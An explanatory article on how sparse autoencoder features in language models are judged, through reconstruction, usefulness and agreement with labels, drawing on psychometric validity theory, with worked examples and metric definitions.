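# Judging learned features in neural networks: reconstruction, usefulness and human agreement as evidence

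## Learned features and the three ways of judging them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and ends with a prediction of the next word. The numbers in between carry whatever the network has computed about the text, but they are unlabeled. Since 2023 many researchers have tried to label them by training a second network that splits the numbers into "features", each of which seems to stand for something a person can name, such as Arabic script, a DNA sequence or a dangerous request. Researchers still disagree about how to tell whether those names are right.

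### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In some layers, each number in the vector is the value of one neuron, which rises for some inputs and falls for others. The obvious way to interpret an activation is to take each neuron in turn, find the inputs that raise its value, and name what those inputs have in common.

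A single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail. It holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

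$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i a_i \mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly it is present. An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Features with nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. This interference is rare if most features are absent most of the time.

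Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They call it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

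Mixed neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two features at right angles, one per neuron, are rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features still do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found mixed neurons. Superposition therefore remains a hypothesis, but it is the main reason for looking for more features than a layer has neurons.

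### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, a researcher can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. The learned set is a dictionary, and the usual tool for learning it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a code $\mathbf{f}$ that has many more numbers than $\mathbf{x}$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

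$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of the code is a latent. A latent has its own row of encoder weights, which settle when it is active, and its own column of the decoder matrix, which is its direction. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

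$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. This penalty is a proxy for L0, the average number of latents active per input, which is the quantity researchers care about. Decoder directions usually have a fixed length of one. Otherwise training could shrink the latents' values and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without changing anything else.

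Many papers use "latent" and "feature" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful. A latent is a coordinate that certainly exists, while a feature is the property someone takes that coordinate to represent.

As a small example, suppose the activation is $\mathbf{x} = (-1.2,\ 1.6,\ 1.0)$ and the SAE has four latents. The encoder weights equal the decoder directions, each latent has a bias of −0.2, and the decoder has no bias.

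| Latent | Direction | Weights times activation | After the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.2 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.56 | −0.76 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Two latents are active. The decoder adds 1.8 times direction 2 to 0.8 times direction 4 to give $(-1.08,\ 1.44,\ 0.8)$, with a squared error of 0.08. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty is 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.04, and the loss is 1.12. Without the bias, the code would be 2.0 and 1.0 and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the loss would rise to 1.20. Training on this loss therefore favours latent values that are a little too small, an effect known as shrinkage.

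The example also shows both problems from the previous section. Directions 1, 2 and 3 all use the first number, so that number changes with three different properties. If properties 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is $(0.4,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and each latent comes out at 0.2 instead of 1.

Most later designs change how the encoder picks the active latents. The TopK SAE (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*) keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and drops the penalty. In the example, $k = 2$ with no bias would return 2.0 and 1.0 exactly. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*) gives each latent a learned threshold, sets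 values below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

The Matryoshka SAE changes the training objective instead. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must each larger group that includes them, up to the full dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design to keep general latents from losing cases to more specific ones. In a model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, including names. In a 1,000-latent dictionary, the matching latent was no longer active on "Lily" because that name had its own latent. The label "female words" would seem right on most examples but wrongly imply that the latent is active on "Lily".

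### No list of true features

Researchers can check a spam filter against messages that people have already sorted, but they have no list of a language model's features to check an SAE against. In *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE tests, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason researchers train SAEs on proxies such as sparsity and reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether their SAE was working, but found nothing satisfactory and relied on a mixture of signals instead, including inspecting the latents by eye.

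Researchers have no list of a network's features, and they have not agreed on what would belong on one. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, "any function of the input", allows arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "a property that humans understand", excludes anything a network discovers before people do. Elhage and colleagues used the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. Single directions may also fail to capture some structure. Shi and colleagues describe findings that models lay out days and months in circles, though they add that this interpretation is contested.

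In place of an answer key, researchers rely on three substitutes.

- **Reconstruction.** How closely does the decoded activation match the original, either in squared error or in its effect on the network's output?
- **Agreement with labels.** A person or a language model looks at texts on which a latent is active and writes a description. How well can a reader who has only the description predict where else the latent is active? When a language model does the predicting, the result is an automated interpretability score.
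- **Usefulness.** Do the latents help with a downstream task, meaning one outside the SAE's training objective?

Work on usefulness has its own vocabulary. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations or latents to detect a labelled property. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change the network's output. *Ablation* means setting a latent to zero, or to a reference value, to see what changes. A *baseline* is a simpler method, given the same information, that a latent must beat to count as useful.

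### One latent, three questions

Suppose a company wants to use an SAE latent that someone has labelled "the user is asking for something harmful" as an alarm. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a similar case in 2025, when they tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful requests to a chat model.

The company can use reconstruction to measure how much of the activation the whole dictionary preserves. This matters for the alarm because no latent captures a property that is lost in the reconstruction. But the calculation doesn't use the label, so the error would be the same if the label were "cooking". The error could also be very low while the dictionary spread harmful intent over twenty latents, none of which tracked it alone.

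Agreement tests the label. A reader who knows only the label sorts a set of prompts into those that should activate the latent and those that should not, and the score is how often the reader is right. This score depends heavily on the prompts. Suppose a latent is labeled "harmful requests" but responds to violent vocabulary. If the set contains only requests for bomb recipes and cake recipes, the reader will score very well. The mistake shows only if the set includes a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, or a harmful request in polite language.

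To judge usefulness, the company would take requests that people have already marked as harmful or harmless and measure how well the latent separates them, compared with an ordinary probe on the same activations. A latent can do well on this test for reasons unrelated to its label or to harm. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating their two sets of prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so the latent classified those prompts very well but was useless for detecting harmful intent.

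A latent that passes all three of these checks might still play no part in what the model does. An SAE learns from activations alone, so, as Bricken and colleagues note, its latents could in principle reflect patterns in the text that the network never uses. Ablation and steering test for this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, likewise separates three claims about a sentiment latent, each of which needs its own test: that it predicts sentiment, that it can be used to steer sentiment, and that it carries the model's own judgement of sentiment. Which result matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the label. Psychologists who design tests study this problem under the name of validity theory.

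### How the dispute arose

In the first trials, researchers built the data themselves, so they knew which features it contained. Conjecture's 2022 interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* found that a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover the known features from toy activations. Dictionaries for language models followed in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that its latents got higher automated interpretability scores than the alternatives. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 latents, and argued case by case that the latents were far more specific than neurons.

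Researchers then trained larger SAEs, and by June 2024 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Researchers compared new designs mainly on reconstruction at a given sparsity, which was the easiest thing to measure. Gao and colleagues had already pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly yet reveal no structure.

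In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues ran eight kinds of test on more than 200 SAEs and found that gains on the proxies did not reliably bring gains in practice. Also in 2025, Smith and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than their SAE latents did, and their team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also reached a negative conclusion about using SAEs for probing and called for stronger baselines.

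Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, that the negative results concern acting on concepts researchers already know, and that SAEs are especially good at finding concepts nobody has thought to look for. The question-mark latent is a fair example, since Smith and colleagues had not set out to find it. But Kantamneni and colleagues report that simple methods without an SAE could find such flaws in datasets about as well.

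## Stating the claim: what validity theory asks for

The case against SAEs as detectors and the case for them as tools of discovery can both be right. A detector has to beat other detectors, but detection accuracy hardly matters for discovery, where the SAE has to turn up something true that its user had not thought of. A researcher therefore needs to write down what a latent is supposed to show before testing it.

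Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier. They had tests of anxiety, rigidity and intelligence, but could not check them by observing those traits directly. Validity theory grew out of their attempts to say what evidence could be used instead, and they still disagree about it.

### Constructs and the network around them

Before the 1940s, test designers cared mainly about predicting later performance, and they validated a test by its correlation with an outcome, called the criterion. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, explains that the criterion may itself need justification. If teachers' ratings are the criterion for an intelligence test, someone can ask what makes the ratings right, and the same question applies to any further standard. The regress stops only when the criterion is the thing of interest itself, such as job performance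 when an employer is hiring.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed cases where no such criterion exists. A construct is an attribute that researchers postulate and expect test performance to reflect. It gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, which connect it to other constructs or to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called the whole system of laws a nomological network, "nomological" meaning "having to do with laws". In a young field the network will be sketchy, but it has to connect to observations somewhere, because otherwise no evidence could count against it.

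In Cronbach and Meehl's main example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating. The further claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because there are other possible explanations, such as academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl imagine some further results. The test correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, although a measure of ambition should correlate with both, so of the two explanations only anxiety fits all the results.

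Several of their rules carry over to latents. One is that a claim has to be specific enough for other people to reject it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test does not measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. "Harmful request" is just as ambiguous. If two safety teams disagreed about whether it covers a novelist's question about poisons, they would disagree about whether a latent deserves the label, even with identical data.

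A failed prediction also has more than one explanation. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Suppose a researcher sets a latent labelled "French" to zero and the model goes on writing French. The latent may not represent French, the network may have a second route to French output, or the researcher may have ablated the latent at too few tokens. The last two explanations are compatible with the label, so a researcher can easily keep a bad label by appealing to them. Cronbach and Meehl therefore required fresh data after any revision. Counterexamples that were used to revise a label cannot also test the new label.

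Cronbach and Meehl also insisted that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". One test can support several inferences, some good and some bad. Their example is a questionnaire on vocational interests with a separate score for each occupation. Most students with high engineering scores were working in engineering 19 years later. This supported the engineering score but raised confidence in the other scores only a little. If thirty scores had all passed such a test, they say, it would be quibbling to claim no confidence in the thirty-first. Dictionaries pose the same problem on a much larger scale. Nobody will validate 16 million latents one at a time. A claim about the whole dictionary can rest on a random sample of them, but not on a handful of attractive examples.

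### Criterion, incremental, convergent and discriminant evidence

*Criterion evidence* is evidence that a score is related to an outcome someone cares about. For the harmful-request alarm, it would be how well the latent separates requests people marked as harmful from other requests.

*Incremental evidence* is the improvement in prediction when the new score joins the measures already available. If $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that a set of measures explains, then

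$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{old + new}} - R^2_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose an old test correlates at 0.6 with the outcome and a new test correlates at 0.5, so the new test explains 25% of the variance on its own. If the two tests correlate at 0.8 with each other, adding the new one raises the explained share only from 36% to 36.1%. If they correlate at 0.2, the share rises to 51%, even though the criterion evidence for the new test is the same in both cases.

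This test is awkward to apply to latents because an SAE computes them from the activation, so a latent cannot contain information about the input that the activation lacks. If a latent improves on a probe trained on the same activation, the reason must be something other than extra information, such as needing fewer labelled examples.

*Convergent evidence* is agreement between different measures of one construct, and *discriminant evidence* is separation from measures of other constructs. The correlations with tenseness and with the older anxiety scale are convergent, and the near-zero correlation with social class is discriminant. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix shows both together. Convergent evidence alone is weak, because a rival construct may predict the same agreement.

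Cronbach and Meehl show how correlations can put limits on a claim about what a test measures. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least $0.40^2$, or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36% is a lower limit on the share that does reflect creativity, though a tentative one, because the overlap might come from some irrelevant part of the task. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl expected usable numbers of this kind to be rare, and did not think a single coefficient could usually express construct validity.

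A very high correlation can even count against a test. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an intelligence test item with a 0.95 correlation with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, since children of the same age should differ in intelligence. Similarly, if a "harmful intent" latent matched a list of violent words almost perfectly, the obvious conclusion would be that it detects violent words.

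For latents, discriminant evidence also includes whether the description fits other latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to findings that a description can predict one latent's activity and also fit unrelated latents. Such a description is true of the latent but does not distinguish it from those others.

### One judgement, or a chain of inferences

Cronbach and Meehl treated construct validity as one of four types, alongside predictive, concurrent and content validity. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated it as the whole of validity, because evidence about a test's content, the outcomes it predicts and the social effects of using it all bears on what the scores mean. On this view, validity is a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations of a score and the actions based on it. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation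 and Use*, had already stressed that this judgement is a matter of degree and that new findings can raise or lower it.

Messick names two main threats to validity, and both affect latents. *Construct underrepresentation* means the test leaves out part of the construct. The "female words" latent that was no longer active on "Lily" is an example. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means the score also depends on something else, as when a chemistry exam is so wordy that it partly tests reading. One form of it is irrelevant easiness, where a stray clue in the question lets people answer correctly for the wrong reason. The question-mark latent that Smith and colleagues found scored well because of such a clue.

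Messick's account is broad, and critics complained that it gave test developers no guidance on where to begin or when to stop. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) offers more of a procedure. Brennan's *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"* (2013) reduces it to two steps, stating the claims that a proposed interpretation or use involves and then evaluating them. Kane's four types of inference are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision rules.

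Suppose a college uses a vocabulary test to place students in French classes. The college scores a student's answers, generalizes from the forty words on the test to the student's whole French vocabulary, extrapolates from vocabulary to the ability to follow a class held in French, and uses a decision rule to turn the score into a class assignment. The argument for the placement fails if any of these steps fails, so the effort should go to the most doubtful one. Here that is probably extrapolation, since some people who know many words cannot follow speech. More marking checks would make the scoring more secure but would not strengthen the argument much. For the alarm, the most doubtful step may well be the one from the collected prompts to what real users write.

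A stronger claim needs more evidence. In an example from Hathcoat, an instructor has twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing. Fairly simple evidence is enough if the instructor takes the scores to indicate only achievement in that course, but a more ambitious interpretation of the same scores would need much more.

### Whether the attribute has to exist

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that most of this is irrelevant to validity. It holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validation should study the process that leads from the attribute to the score, not the attribute's correlations with other attributes.

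In *The end of construct validity*, Borsboom and his co-authors support the objection with an example from chemistry. Early chemists interpreted some measurements as readings of phlogiston, a substance they believed was released by burning. If validity means support from current evidence and theory, those interpretations were valid until chemists rejected the theory and invalid afterwards, even though the instruments had not changed. Borsboom and his co-authors call such consequences absurd.

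Cronbach and Meehl could reply that they claimed only that current evidence can support a construct. In their account, researchers adopt a construct without ever demonstrating that it is correct.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, asks which account of validity suits machine learning, focusing on capabilities such as reasoning. He argues that Borsboom's account demands too much because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Messick's and Kane's accounts avoid that problem but offer little help in working out what reasoning is. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, and wants researchers to draw it up before they build a benchmark. Psychologists struggle to fill in such networks because they cannot test the same people on dozens of constructs,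 whereas machine learning researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model.

He considers the reply that interpretability research might find the internal causes that Borsboom requires, but judges the results so far too narrow because they concern places, objects such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and operations such as addition. This objection is fair if the construct is reasoning, but much weaker for a latent, because claims about latents are usually that narrow. Researchers can also change a latent and observe the effects, so experiments can address Borsboom's causal question. They still need the nomological network to know which effects to expect.

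Researchers can have a good theory of validity and still apply it badly. In *Is construct validation valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron examine questionnaires on well-being. They find the logic of construct validation defensible, but argue that in practice researchers run a narrow set of statistical tests and avoid the question of what well-being is. Interpretability researchers could easily make the same mistake by reporting benchmark scores without saying what they take a feature to be.

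### What a score means and whether to use it

Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to Messick's single judgement. He argues that what a score means and whether anyone should use it for a given purpose are separate questions. For example, students may have to pass a biology exam to graduate. A close match with the curriculum supports the claim that the exam measures knowledge of biology, but does not show that schools should withhold diplomas from students who fail. Evidence that the requirement kept more students in school would not show that the exam measured knowledge of biology. Neither kind of evidence can make up for a lack of the other. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the integrated judgement that Messick called for.

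Messick (1979), in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, treated the adequacy of a measure as a scientific question and the appropriateness of its use as an ethical one. Yet *Foundations of Validity* (1993) calls the meaningfulness, appropriateness and usefulness of inferences inseparable. Shepard (2016), replying to Cizek, also defends a definition of validity that includes critical aspects of use. Kane, whom Cizek quotes, defends including use partly on practical grounds, since moving it under another heading would mean rewriting much of the standard advice to test developers. Cizek replies that this advice should be rewritten.

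The defenders have a better argument when the interpretation already includes a use. Suppose a school readiness test sorts children into those who are ready and those who would benefit from waiting a year. Testing that claim requires evidence that low-scoring children do better if they wait, which a correlation with later grades does not provide. Cizek acknowledges that using a measure occasionally exposes a fault in it. In one experiment, men packed golf balls more slowly than women because the assembly line stood too close for people with longer arms, so the measure of packing speed partly reflected arm length.

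Interpretability researchers are having much the same argument about fidelity and usefulness. If Cizek is right, a latent that performs worse than a linear probe is a poor choice of detector, but its label may still be correct. Likewise, excellent reconstruction does not justify deploying anything. His list of evidence for use includes costs and alternatives to testing, and a baseline is one such alternative. The defenders' point also applies here. The label "makes the model refuse" includes a claim about intervention that no collection of activating texts could settle.

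Whether a feature is useful also depends on the purpose. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of language identity, which someone steering a model into French wants to strengthen and someone building a multilingual search engine may want to remove.

### Four claims about a latent

A researcher who labels a latent "French" might mean any of these:

- The latent is active on French text and inactive on other text.
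- Its value predicts whether a document is in French.
- Adding its direction to the activations makes the model write French.
- The network itself represents French along this direction, and later layers use it.

The first two are more closely related than the others, but either can be true without the other. A latent that is active only on French question words has an accurate description but would miss most French sentences. A latent can also predict a property because of some accident of the dataset.

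Under Borsboom's definition, the evidence needed depends on which attribute the latent is supposed to measure. A latent can be a valid measure of the text's language whether or not the network uses that information. Evidence for that is not enough to show that the latent measures a variable inside the network. Steering tests how the latent's direction affects the output, so it does not show what makes the latent active.

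Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish four outcomes. *Recoverability* is whether a method finds the target structure, where someone can specify it. *Semantic interpretability* is whether a description makes predictions that distinguish the latent from alternatives. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is whether an explanation identifies computations that the original model uses, and *behavioural utility* is success on a stated task. They also grade evidence as weak, moderate or stronger for each claim in its setting, not for the paper as a whole. For a description, selected activating examples are weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen examples are moderate, and success on near misses and counterexamples is stronger.

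They illustrate the gap between control and mechanism with a small example, based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. A model has three internal numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives $\mathbf{h}_A = (2, 0, 1)$ and input B gives $\mathbf{h}_B = (0, 0, 0)$, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The third number produces this difference. The first also differs between the inputs, but nothing downstream reads it. Now a researcher copies A's component along $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ into B:

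$$\mathbf{h}'_B = \mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top(\mathbf{h}_A - \mathbf{h}_B) = (1, 1, 0)$$

The output for B becomes 1, as it is for A. The direction distinguishes the inputs, and changing it changes the output as predicted. But the third number is still zero. The intervention changed the output through the second number, which the model was not using. The example proves that this can happen, but not that it happens often in trained SAEs. The opposite error is also possible. If a network has redundant routes, ablating a feature it uses may leave the output unchanged.

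Shi and colleagues divide the claims more finely, into six levels:

1. *Representation:* some decoder can predict the feature from the activation better than a predictor without access to it.
2. *Accessibility:* a stated class of decoders can read the feature to a stated accuracy.
3. *Identification:* a method recovers the feature's actual direction, up to sign and scale.
4. *Functional substitution:* the model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
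5. *Causal deployment:* intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. *Mechanistic faithfulness:* the account correctly predicts what happens in new counterfactual cases.

Although the levels are numbered, meeting one does not necessarily mean meeting those below it, or make the next achievable. For example, a decoder can read features accurately even when the data do not determine their directions, and a reconstruction can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

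Accessibility also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues store two binary features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, the best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A decoder with a ReLU explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, which is about 95% when $p = 0.05$. A poor score from a linear probe therefore does not prove that a feature is absent.

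None of the six levels is about usefulness. Shi and colleagues, like Cizek, leave usefulness to a separate inquiry, while Lamsiyah and colleagues put it alongside the other outcomes.

### Where the analogy strains

The word "latent" can mislead here. In psychology, a latent variable is an unobserved attribute. An SAE's latent is a number anyone can compute, so it corresponds to the test score, and the feature corresponds to the attribute.

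The order of work also differs. Psychologists start with anxiety, which existed before any test for it, and then write questions to measure it. SAE training produces the latents first, and someone names them afterwards, so the same procedure supplies both the candidate features and the measurements of them. Psychologists can discard a failed anxiety test without doubting that anxiety exists, but if a latent fails, there may be no independent reason to think that its feature exists.

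A closer parallel is factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind the correlations among many test scores. Cronbach and Meehl note that researchers can treat these factors as a convenient frame of reference or as real dimensions, which carries a heavy burden of proof. A frame is good if it supports many inferences directly. Two SAEs of different sizes can divide the same activations differently and both be good frames, but that does not make both of them lists of the variables the network itself uses. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that the models of modern test theory make consistent sense only if their latent variables are real. An SAE is a different kind of model, so its users can still treat its features as a convenient frame, provided they make only the modest claims that this supports.

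Interpretability researchers have an advantage over psychologists. Much psychological evidence comes from differences between people, and Borsboom and colleagues warn that a causal interpretation of those differences does not carry over to any individual person. By contrast, a latent varies across inputs to a single network, and a researcher can run the same input twice with only that latent changed.

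The table matches claims with evidence, using the "French" latent as an example. It also includes a claim about the whole dictionary and one about practical use.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not support it by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary preserves the activations | Low squared error; little change in the network's output when reconstructions replace activations | Readable labels; one latent that works well |
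| The latent is active on French text and not on other text | Correct predictions on unseen text, including near misses such as Spanish or French names in English | A list of top activating examples; low reconstruction error |
| The latent predicts whether a document is French | Accuracy on new documents, with checks for accidental clues and a baseline given the same information | A correlation in the training data; a plausible description |
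| Changing the latent makes the model write French | More French than after equally large changes in other directions, with side effects measured | A few chosen successes; activity on French text |
| The network itself uses this direction to represent French | Interventions that leave the rest of the activation intact, tests of alternative pathways, and correct predictions in new cases | Probe accuracy; successful steering |
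| The latent is worth using for a particular task | A comparison with the alternatives on errors, costs and side effects in that task | Support for any of the other claims |

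## Measuring reconstruction and sparsity

The easiest claim to test in that table is that the dictionary preserves the activations. The two measures, squared error at the layer and the change in the network's output, do not always agree.

### Error at the layer

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$ over many tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and networks, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. One minus that ratio is the fraction of variance explained:

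$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}$$

In the four-latent example, L0 (the average number of active latents) was 2 and the squared error was 0.08. Some papers also report the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction. In the example it is 0.999, because most of the error was shrinkage and cosine similarity ignores length. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) measure shrinkage separately, as the number $\gamma$ that makes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}/\gamma$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{x}$. In the example $\gamma$ is 0.88, and dividing the reconstruction by it cuts the squared error to 0.01.

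All these numbers depend on the text. O'Neill and his co-authors trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, and these explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs. SAEs also reconstruct early tokens more easily, so Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) left out the first 200 tokens of each text in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Error at the output

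A small reconstruction error might affect information that later layers depend on. To check, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction while the network is running and usually measure how much the cross-entropy loss increases. This loss is the average negative log probability that the network assigned to the actual next token.

Loss depends only on the probability the network gives the right token. Suppose the network gives the right token 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities. The loss does not change, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence rises from 0 to 0.42 because it compares the whole distributions.

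It is hard to say whether a given increase in loss is large, so many papers convert it to a percentage called loss recovered. If $H$ is the clean loss, $H^*$ the loss with the SAE and $H_0$ the loss when something uninformative replaces the activation, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H}$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses zeros as the replacement, so an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0% and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100%. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a KL score on the same scale.

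The choice of replacement makes a big difference. Suppose the clean loss is 2.5 and the loss with the SAE is 2.7.

| Replacement | Its loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10 | 7.3 / 7.5 | 97% |
| The mean activation | 5 | 2.3 / 2.5 | 92% |

The SAE and the damage it does, 0.2, are the same in both rows. Zeroing a layer's activations hurts a network so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% by this measure, yet with the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the losses used to calculate it.

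Error at the layer and error at the output also do not always change together. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for the Qwen3 models with a target L0 of 80 or 160. The higher L0 barely changed the variance explained, but it generally reduced the damage to the network's loss. Gao and colleagues found a smooth relation between the two kinds of error when only dictionary size varied, but the relation did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training.

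An error's effect on the loss depends on its direction as well as its size. Engels and colleagues cite a finding by Gurnee that SAE errors raise the loss more than random errors of the same size. Follow-up work found no such gap when the comparison errors pointed along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other errors in directions where activations normally vary.

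### Equal sparsity, and its limits

An SAE can nearly always reduce its reconstruction error by activating more latents. Perfect reconstruction is trivial when the number of active latents equals the number of dimensions in the activation. A lower error is therefore weak evidence that one SAE design is better than another, unless both have the same L0.

Researchers train each design at several L0 values and compare the curves, because the result can depend on which L0 is used. Karvonen and colleagues recommend values from 20 to 200. They found clear differences below 100, where BatchTopK reconstructed best and the original ReLU design worst, but most designs were about equal between 100 and 500.

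Gao and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary is a looser bottleneck because the choice of active latents itself carries information. Picking 32 latents from 65,536 conveys about 64 more bits than picking 32 from 16,384, so some of a larger dictionary's advantage is due to size alone.

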